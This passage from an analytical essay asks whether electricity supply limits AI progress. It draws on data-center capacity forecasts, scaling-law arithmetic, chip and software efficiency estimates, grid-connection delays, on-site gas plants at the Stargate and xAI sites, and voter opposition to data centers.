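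The IEA's newer figures are similar, though they cover all data centers. Spencer and Singh expect American capacity to grow from 52 GW in 2025 to 100 GW in 2030. This 48 GW increase is close to the 45 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI projected for AI alone, so the two projections agree only if nearly all of the new American capacity is for AI. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the November *World Energy Outlook* lists 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 GW.

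All of these figures are for capacity, the most power the installed equipment could draw, and data centers rarely come close to it. Servers sit idle at times and seldom reach their rated maximum even when busy. Developers also tend to ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, then fill the building with servers over several years. Spencer and Singh find that the world's data centers used 48% of their capacity on average in 2025.

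Assuming that data centers always run at full capacity can produce an error large enough to undermine an argument. The world had 114 GW of data-center capacity in 2025. Multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 999 TWh, about double the actual consumption and almost exactly what the IEA projects for 2030.

The 50 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI projected would use 438 TWh a year if it ran constantly at full power. If it averaged 49% of full power, as the IEA expects American data centers to do in 2030, it would use 215 TWh. At Epoch AI's estimate of 60–80%, it would use 263 to 350 TWh. The higher figures are plausible because AI chips are too expensive to leave idle, so AI sites may well be busier than the average data center. Power companies have to plan for close to the full 50 GW anyway, because the servers might all be busy on the same hot afternoon.

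### World totals and local supply

Yearly global totals show that AI does not use enough electricity to strain the general supply. Data centers of every kind use 1.7% of the world's electricity today, and the IEA projects about 3% in 2030. Anyone who argues that the world lacks the energy to build transformative AI has to explain why so small a share would be out of reach, or expect AI to grow much faster than the IEA does.

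Growth in total electricity generation does not ensure that a company can power a gigawatt of computers at a particular site next spring. Solar panels may add 600 TWh a year, but only in daylight and in places that may be thousands of kilometers from the data center.

Demand is also concentrated. The United States accounted for 46% of the world's data-center electricity use in 2025, and in the April base case it and China account for almost four-fifths of the growth to 2030. Within the United States, developers concentrate on a few regions. By January 2026, large users, most of them data centers, had applied to connect more than 230 GW to the main Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded 85 GW. Spencer and Singh warn that many of these projects will never be built. If they all were, and drew 48% of their capacity, they would use about 970 TWh a year, roughly what the IEA expects all the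 world's data centers to use in 2030.

A single training run can cause the same kind of trouble. At 16 GW, the top of Epoch AI and EPRI's range, a three-month run would use 35 TWh, about 0.1% of the world's electricity in 2030. But it would need the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors throughout, and the developer could not start it without getting grid connections or gas turbines in time.

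## How much AI capability a given amount of power buys

Electricity forecasts estimate how much power AI will use, but not how much capability that power will produce. The resource argument holds only if greater capability keeps requiring more energy, because otherwise AI could keep improving within a fixed energy supply.

### Why each gain costs more than the last

In *The Thermodynamics of Capital*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, Te Li (2026) argues that the energy needed for intelligence "rises faster than intelligence itself". Li bases this claim on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to its size and the computing and data used to train it. According to Li, improving a model by a fixed percentage takes a much larger percentage increase in computing.

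Scaling laws usually predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law, in plots that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces. If C is the computing used in training, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, then:

loss = A × C^(−α)

For a simple example, let A be 1 and α be 0.05.

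| Computing | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 |

Each step takes ten times as much computing as the one before and lowers the loss by a little less. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing. With the same chips and software, it would also take about a million times the energy, so Li is right that returns diminish. People outside the collapse literature agree that computing matters this much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls more computing "the key to AI progress".

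But a small fall in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains the company's record of loss, which he calls log-perplexity. To calculate it, researchers give the model some text and look up the probability it assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

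According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance. It would be hard to guess from those percentages that the last step separates a chatbot from a research mathematician. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Without such a prediction, we can't infer from diminishing returns in loss whether returns in ability are diminishing too.

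A scaling law also holds software and chips fixed while the amount of computing grows. Li allows for this by limiting the claim to "current technological paradigms", but software and chips have both been changing quickly.

### Better chips and better software

The 30–40% yearly gain in leading chips' computing per watt is in arithmetic, whereas Dettmers worried about moving data. Recent hardware has done better at moving data than he suggested. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the same stock of chips grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips. Even if the electricity those chips need doubled over the year, the agent work they could do per unit of electricity more than doubled.

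Software has improved faster than chips. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing later models need to reach a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold in *The Price of Progress*.

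Epoch AI's figure is for training a model and Gundlach and colleagues' is for running one, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition keeps prices near cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining decline to better software.

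On these estimates, a threefold software gain and a 1.35-fold chip gain combine into a roughly fourfold gain each year, which cuts the energy needed for a given level of AI performance by about three-quarters.

### Falling prices and falling energy use

Prices have fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did so for 0.04 cents a question.

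The price in that example fell 725-fold in 18 months, whereas the average rate would give only about a 47-fold fall. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) estimates that prices fell about 30-fold over the previous year, and Gundlach and colleagues cite work that found a fall of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

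These price declines don't show that energy use fell. Electricity costs far less than the chips that use it, so a company can cut its prices sharply without saving any energy. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers charge a premium when they are first to reach a level of performance, then lose it to competitors. Nils Lehr, a reader, added that AI companies are making large losses, so investors may be paying for some of the discount.

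Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI performance has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. If they are comparing compound rates, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Together with a threefold software gain, this accounts for roughly a 4.5-fold fall in the price of AI performance, leaving a factor of almost three unexplained. Some of that may come from software gains that Gundlach and colleagues' method misses, but any part that comes from lower profit margins or subsidies saves no electricity.

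Direct measurements of energy per task would be better evidence, but Li notes that technology firms have declined to publish comprehensive energy figures for their newest systems. Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours for a short chatbot message is an outside estimate for one date, so it can't show a trend. A series of such figures could also mislead. Energy per request might rise because people have moved from asking questions to assigning agents a day's work, even while each piece of work takes less energy. The fourfold yearly fall is therefore inferred from chips and software, and it could be well off in either direction.

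### The faster fall in loss in 2026

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's loss record for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

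Steady growth in computing power would not produce this. Under a power law, a constant growth rate in computing lowers the loss by a constant percentage each year, so the absolute fall shrinks slightly from year to year. Something else must have changed, perhaps because OpenAI found much better methods, suddenly increased its computing power, or did both.

A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues for both in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and caught up on computing in a few large steps. The simple scaling law above makes this plausible. If α is 0.05, lowering loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the computing. Frontier training computing has grown fivefold a year, so that is a little over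 two years of normal growth, and computing alone might explain the whole fall. But if α is 0.04, the fall needs 90 times the computing, and better software would have to explain much more of it.

Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would do much to settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have also had to explain why two broader indexes of capability show no similar break. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

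Loss also leaves out a large part of recent progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open reasoning models with similar pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall.

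The extra capability still required energy. Reinforcement learning uses computing, and reasoning models use more of it on every answer because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. Some of the acceleration on the other three measures may also have come from letting models use more computing per task.

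So the 2026 record is good evidence that progress has not stalled, and weaker evidence about how much of it came from software.

### Three years on today's power

Suppose that governments or shortages froze AI's total power use today, but chips and software kept improving at recent rates. After three years, chips whose energy efficiency improves 1.35-fold a year would do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same power. Software that improves threefold a year would make each unit of computing 27 times as productive, so effective compute would grow about 66-fold.

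| Assumption | Gain from chips | Gain from software | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 2.5 | 27 | 66 |
| Low end of the estimates | 2.2 | 23 | 50 |
| High end of the estimates | 2.7 | 64 | 176 |
| Software improves at half speed | 2.5 | 5.2 | 13 |
| Software stops improving | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The table assumes that companies replace every chip by the end of the period. If only half the power went to new chips, the central figure would be 47. The software gain requires retraining the models but no new hardware.

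The freeze would still slow AI down. With training compute growing fivefold a year and software improving threefold, effective compute for the largest models grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold in three years. The 66-fold gain during a three-year freeze would take about a year and a half at that pace, so the freeze would set developers back by roughly 18 months. Under the simple scaling law, a 66-fold gain lowers loss by 19%, compared with the 16% fall in OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and the model that began doing groundbreaking mathematics.

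If the total power supply for AI were frozen, developers could also divide it differently. In 2025 the largest single training run drew less than 1% of the average power that AI-focused data centers used. A company that could gather enough chips at sites with enough power could make its largest run ten times bigger without raising the world total, though this would leave less for ordinary users. An energy limit would stop training runs from growing only if it were much tighter than a freeze or applied at particular sites.

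### Whether software progress needs more computing

The example's weak point is its assumption that software would keep improving threefold a year. Researchers find better methods by training models and seeing what works, which takes a lot of computing. Every estimate of software progress comes from years in which computing was growing fast, and nobody has observed frontier AI research over three years with a fixed supply of computing.

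Some improvements also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design that splits a model into specialized parts saves only 10% of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If runs stopped growing, researchers would miss the gains that appear only at larger sizes, and what looks like past software progress would turn out to have come partly from growth in computing.

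Davidson accepts that this counts against a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. He expects the effect to be small because he thinks companies compare old and new methods every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. He is guessing about company practice, and he asks companies to publish the data needed to check it.

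OpenAI's history gives the objection some support. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining in that period, then years of research without more scale did little to reduce the loss. The models still became much more capable through reinforcement learning and reasoning. OpenAI may also have used better pretraining methods to make its models cheaper to run, which would not show up in the loss.

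Even under a freeze, better chips would allow 2.5 times as many experiments after three years, and better software would reduce the computing each one needs. AI systems could also help choose which experiments to run. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and according to Lorica he expects AI itself to contribute. But good ideas may get harder to find, and AI systems doing research would need power too. A gain of about 13-fold, as in the half-speed row, seems a reasonable cautious assumption. Only the last row comes close to supporting the resource argument, and it assumes that software research stops producing any gains.

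### The rebound effect

Like the collapse writers, Li expects the rebound effect to outweigh these gains, because companies use more computing as it gets cheaper, and none can hold back alone without falling behind its rivals.

Recent figures support this. If the energy needed for a given piece of work fell fourfold in 2025 while AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity, the amount of work rose about sixfold. If people had wanted only the same amount of work as before, electricity use would have fallen by three-quarters. Spending on computing is also rising, according to Epoch AI, by fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

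The rebound effect increases AI's use of energy and other resources without limiting its capabilities. If supply could not rise, companies would have to drop their least valuable uses of AI, but they could still use the more efficient methods.

The same reasoning applies to a shrinking energy supply. If AI's power fell by 10% a year for three years and chipmakers delivered no new chips, software progress at its recent pace would still raise effective compute about 20-fold, as long as the old chips kept working. That condition is difficult to meet because chips wear out, so a lasting failure of chip supply threatens AI more than a gradual loss of electricity.

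Because software improvements let AI do more with the same amount of electricity, the electricity caps Jancovici and Ferreboeuf propose would limit AI's environmental damage more reliably than they would limit its abilities. Someone who wanted a cap to prevent transformative AI would have to keep lowering it as software improved.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has reached its present abilities using about half a percent of the world's electricity. OpenAI's models have made major advances in mathematics, and coding agents find and fix faults in large programs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are also getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

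These systems are not yet transformative. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two highest-ranked, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Nobody knows how much additional effective compute would close that gap, or whether a lack of compute causes it.

The claim that limits will arrive before transformative AI has become harder to defend as a result. Supporters once had to argue only that AI's demand for energy would outgrow the supply. Now they have to argue that the gains still available on today's power are too small to reach transformative AI, or that something will interrupt the supply of power or chips within the next few years.

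## Power shortages at grids and construction sites

AI companies already struggle to get power where they want to build. Morales, reporting on the IEA's November outlook, writes that grids are now a tighter bottleneck than chips. According to Gillett, Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. These complaints are the strongest current evidence that energy constrains AI, because they come from people who want it to grow. But they are about power supply at particular places, so how much the shortages limit AI depends on how long they last and whether companies can get around them.

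### Why the building is ready before the power

Builders can put up a data center in one to two years, but a grid connection usually takes longer because the grid operator must first check that the new site won't overload anything. In the procedure Gillett describes, engineers simulate the flow of power at peak demand with the new site added. If a line or substation would overload, they estimate the cost of upgrading it, and the applicant decides whether to go on. In a second study, they work out how to connect the site physically and produce another quote. If the applicant accepts, both sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building.

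Grid operators generally study connection requests in the order they arrive, and each study assumes that earlier applicants will go ahead with their upgrades. When one withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests filed since 2000. Many of these requests were never serious, because filing costs little and developers submit the same project in several places to see which moves fastest. Longer waits encourage more of these filings.

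The queue to connect to the main Texas grid grew from more than 230 GW in January 2026 to more than 410 GW by April, and data centers made up over 87% of the April total. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, dismisses 311 GW as phantom data centers, which would leave about 46 GW of real ones.

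New power plants wait in a similar queue, so extra supply arrives late too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to operating. In 2005 the median wait for a connection was under 20 months. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that the industry "got out of practice" during 25 years of little growth in demand.

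Equipment is scarce as well. Substations need transformers to change the voltage, and a large transformer cannot ship until every part is ready. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for tap-changer bushings, one of those parts. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have orders for the next three to four years on their main equipment lines. Manufacturers are expanding, but a new factory takes two or three years to build, and the one Hitachi announced in September 2025 should open in 2028.

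The table combines these waits with figures from the bank Rabobank, the property company JLL, Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* and the National Insulation Association's *AI Data Center Boom Poses Challenges for Power Generation*.

| What the developer waits for | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the data center | 1–2 years | Rabobank |
| US grid connection | 3–7 years | Rabobank |
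| Grid connection in the main data-center markets | over 4 years on average | JLL |
| Grid connection in the most congested cities | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| New transmission lines | 5–10 years | Wood Mackenzie |
| Bushings for a large transformer | 3–5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | up to 7 years | National Insulation Association |

These waits overlap, so adding them together would overstate the delay. Developers can also apply for power well before they start building. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a project can take more than four years from buying the land to delivery anyway, so a seven-year wait for a connection doesn't mean that a finished building goes without power for six years.

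### Abilene and two later Stargate sites

Developers got power quickly for Stargate in Abilene, Texas. Gillett puts the cost of the 1.2 GW campus at well over $40 billion and compares its peak draw to that of 313,000 typical American homes. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that the first part was running, about 15 months after construction began. The land came from Lancium, which prepares sites with a grid connection in place or on the way, so some of the wait for power was over before construction began. Even so, the campus will use on-site generation as well as the grid, according to Latitude Media. Labor was also short, and companies have paid inflated wages and housed workers on the site.

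OpenAI's next campus in the area, Stargate Frontier, is under construction in neighboring Shackelford County and relies much more on on-site power. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reports that in November the state permitted 620 gas engines there, totaling 2,582 MW. An earlier permit covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs.

The developers of the Stargate site in New Mexico planned two gas-fired plants and asked for permits that would cap each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 public comments and postponed their decision from April to July 2026. Oracle, which is developing the site for OpenAI, then withdrew the turbine applications and applied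 to use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

Fuel cells still need gas, and the site had no pipeline. In March the state refused to let one cross its land. In May federal regulators opened a full review, which ruled out the August 2026 start date in the pipeline contract. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes the site as under construction and projects it will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips in late 2028. Either forecast implies a delay of about two years.

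### Memphis and Southaven

When xAI opened its Colossus data center in a converted warehouse in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for more grid power. Gillett writes that xAI planned to switch to the grid after the utility had upgraded its transmission lines and keep the turbines for emergencies.

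People living near the site breathed exhaust from its 35 turbines. The economist Paul Krugman's *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* quotes a May 2025 Politico report that none of the turbines had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. South Memphis already led Tennessee in emergency-room visits for asthma. The turbines had no permits at the time. On July 2, despite local protests, Shelby County issued permits for 15 of them, with emission standards.

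xAI used turbines again for Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organization NAACP sued on April 14, 2026. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 gas turbines there between August and December 2025 without the required air permits, according to Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged emissions as over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. That would be about twenty times the threshold the New Mexico developers were trying to stay under.

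The US Justice Department tried to get the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi dismissed on constitutional grounds, but a federal judge refused on October 19. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that xAI also lost its own motion to dismiss. The court has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

xAI's data center in Memphis shows that an impatient company with enough money can run a frontier data center almost without the grid. xAI did this partly by exposing other people to the pollution, and a ruling against it would make the method slower and more expensive for any company that uses it.

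### Five gigawatts out of sixteen

Many articles in 2026 repeated a finding by the market research firm Sightline Climate (2026) that only about 5 of the 16 GW of data centers planned for the year were under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline tracks 777 sites of more than 50 MW announced worldwide since 2024, and about 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline expected that 30–50% of the 16 GW would not open that year.

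Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports from the same Sightline research that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, a record, and that 2026 was on track to beat it. Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects and did not say that the industry was stalling. If 50% to 70% of the 16 GW due in 2026 opened on time, the year's additions would be about 8 to 11 GW, at least a third more than in 2025.

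Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the stronger version of the claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article, which compared Sightline's 5 GW with the 12 GW planned in the United States. Within days, other outlets reported that half of the country's planned data centers had been delayed or canceled.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think even the original figure is far too low. They found from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Most of the "missing" capacity, they say, came from inexperienced developers who had announced huge sites without financing or equipment. For example, one company announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but the land still shows no sign of work. Their forecast for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves changed by only about 1% in six months.

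SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a reason to disparage rivals. But forecasters without that motive also expect many delays along with fast growth. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) expects only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time, but still forecasts that American data-center demand will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects developers to build half of the proposed sites over 100 MW. Failed announcements are normal in this industry, so they are a poor measure of how severe the power shortage is.

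### Nineteen percent against two percent

In November 2026 the insurance broker Howden reported that the power going to American data centers has risen by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while the grid's capacity has grown by 2% a year (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*).

Data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so their 19% growth rate applies to a much smaller amount than the grid's 2% rate. For every 100 units of grid capacity, data centers would need roughly 1 more unit the next year, while the grid would add 2. At these rates the grid was adding twice as much capacity as data centers were taking, though other users wanted some of it and much of it was in the wrong place. If both rates continued, data centers' share would reach about 11% in 2030, and only around then would they need all of the grid's new capacity.

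The 19% annual growth rate also can't describe electricity consumption. It would mean that data centers' power use grew 77-fold in 25 years and that they used about 0.5% of American electricity in 2010, when they used about 2%. Howden may be measuring the capacity of a narrower group of sites, which would have grown faster as companies moved work out of their own server rooms.

Howden also calculated that if data centers' share of the grid stayed at 5%, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, around 110 GW, from other sources by 2030. Most of that gap arises because demand would grow to 2.4 times its 2025 level and the grid to 1.1 times, which would leave 54% of demand uncovered. Howden considers this outcome unlikely, and nothing requires the share to stay at 5%.

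TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* says that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times" and that the AI boom could halt by 2030. This confuses the ratio of two growth rates with the ratio of demand to supply. If demand were ten times supply, nine-tenths of the data centers would have no electricity. TechRadar had run a similar headline in June, *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (Amir, 2026), but that one was based on a report by the research firm Gartner, which suggested that access to power might limit AI by 2030 more than chips do. Gartner's concern about a bottleneck is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that growth could halt.

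### On-site power

The most common way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to build a power plant beside the data center. Thomas reports that developers in Texas alone have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power. Nationwide, S&P Global counts plans for 180 GW of power plants at data centers and expects about 50 GW within five years.

On-site power costs more than grid power, but not enough to deter an AI company. Wood Mackenzie estimates that a new gas plant needs $78–100 per megawatt-hour to pay for itself, compared with recent Texas market prices of $30–40. For a site drawing 1 GW all year, the difference is $330–610 million. Such a site costs $40–50 billion to build and fill with computers, so the extra cost each year is around 1% of that, far less than the cost of leaving the computers unused for a year.

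Even well-funded developers face a shortage of turbines, which is why OpenAI's supplier is using hundreds of small engines. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has turned to fuel cells. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company wants 4 GW of them for a planned $24 billion computing center at Starbase, Texas. That is only $6,000 per kilowatt, so the price almost certainly excludes the computers. Gas sites also need pipelines and air permits, as the New Mexico developers found.

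AI training also causes power problems because thousands of chips start and stop work together, making a site's demand jump up and down. A large grid can absorb much of this variation, but a small private one can absorb less. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that these swings are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Wood Mackenzie thinks technical and regulatory hurdles keep most developers from building power plants beside data centers. Sightline found that only 3% of the sites due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on their own power.

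BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that all the gas plants announced for American data centers would also add emissions equivalent to 10% of the power sector's 2025 total. Many are supposed to be temporary, but BloombergNEF warns that owners may find it profitable to keep them running. Google is building a cleaner version in the Texas Panhandle, a data center with more than 1 GW of wind, solar, storage and gas beside it (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*). But renewables have played a very small part so far because they take up more land and cannot run on demand.

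### Batteries and flexible demand

A cheaper option is to use the grid except when it is busiest. Operators size power lines for a few peak hours a year, and much of the system has spare capacity the rest of the time. Gillett cites a study which found that grids covering most of the United States could take another 76 GW of demand if the new users disconnected for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of the time. No interruption would last more than a few hours, so batteries could keep the computers running.

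Four-hour batteries cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, compared with about $2,500 for an efficient gas plant. Batteries for a 1 GW site would therefore cost $1.3 billion, roughly 3% of the site's cost. If this works as the study suggests, rules cause a large part of the queue. Utilities would have to offer connections they can interrupt, and developers would have to accept them.

The method fails if the shortage outlasts the batteries, or if a region lacks generation for far more than 22 hours a year. It also frees less capacity when applied to ordinary customers. Gillett calculates that installers would have to fit solar panels and batteries at nearly 175,000 homes to match one 2 GW data center.

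Regulators are also clearing out speculative requests. A utility in Ohio began requiring financial commitments from large users, and its queue shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Texas now charges at least $100,000 for a study and makes applicants prove they control the land. BloombergNEF finds that most such policies are too new to tell whether they connect data centers sooner.

### Moving elsewhere

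Developers who can't get power in one place often go to another. S&P Global (2026) says the main obstacle is a lack of transmission lines and substations, which is pushing projects into new regions. It expects data centers' grid demand in 2026 to grow by more than 50% in both Ohio and Iowa, and to more than double in Indiana. The largest companies hold land in several places so that they can drop a site without losing much time, though they may pay for land they never use.

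Companies can also build data centers abroad. BloombergNEF's report, which covers Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia, finds that some emerging markets connect data centers relatively quickly. It warns that faster connections can mean burning more coal where grids depend on it. Moving also helps only while some places still have room for data centers and want them, and willing places are getting harder to find.

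### Bills and ballots

On November 3, 2026, American voters rejected data-center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, as did 70% of adults under 30.

Electricity bills are a large part of the reason. Arshad describes a study in *Nature Energy* by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, who estimated that data centers raised 2025 wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6–10% if suppliers passed it all on. Across the four grids they studied, data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused. Other customers are likely to pay part of the rest.

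The connection queue worsens the shortage by keeping new power plants off the grid. In PJM, a grid that covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to reserve enough generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. According to Gillett, the bill would have been 63% lower if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more.

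Knuhtsen and colleagues play down local opposition. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed data center moratoriums, but mostly in places where few were planned. Maine, for example, had less than 5 MW planned. The researchers argue that the projects opponents defeat usually existed only on paper, and that a well-funded developer moves elsewhere.

They wrote that in June, and the November elections weakened the argument, because a developer can easily avoid one hostile county but not a dozen hostile states. Texas has been the easiest large state to build in, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all data-center permits until the state adopts new safeguards. She says she cannot stop projects that already have permits, and Thomas expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW of on-site gas before she takes office on January 19. Thomas warns in another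 headline that newly elected governors could pause 41% of the country's planned data centers.

### Krugman's energy wall

In 2025, Krugman wrote about AI hitting an "energy wall." He argued that the United States did not have nearly enough generating capacity for the data centers under construction, and cited xAI's turbines as evidence. His main worry was a recession. Investment in computers and related equipment had accounted for more than half of US economic growth in the first half of that year. If companies realized they could not power their data centers, they might suddenly stop spending, as telecom companies did after the boom of the late 1990s.

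Gillett, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress*, attributes power shortages to problems delivering electricity rather than a lack of it. In Texas, 42% of capacity sat unused half the time in 2024. S&P Global agrees that American grids have a lot of spare generating capacity for most of the year, but still expects a near-term shortage.

Krugman is right that power is short at peak hours, and Gillett is right that there is a surplus during the rest of the year, but they differ on the remedy. Flexible connections and faster studies would make room for many data centers within a year or two if Gillett is right, whereas Krugman's view implies that the country needs new power plants, which take much longer.

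Gillett's argument is stronger for the next few years, since most data centers could run on batteries during peaks in demand. Krugman's gets stronger later in the decade. Wood Mackenzie calculates that even if data-center demand grew by only 13% a year, the United States would need 13.2 GW of new gas plants annually from 2026 to 2035, over three times what it added in each of the last three years. Coal plants with more than 94 GW of capacity are also due to close over the next decade. SemiAnalysis blames the shortages on both generation and transmission, and adds that utilities often face no penalty for delivering late.

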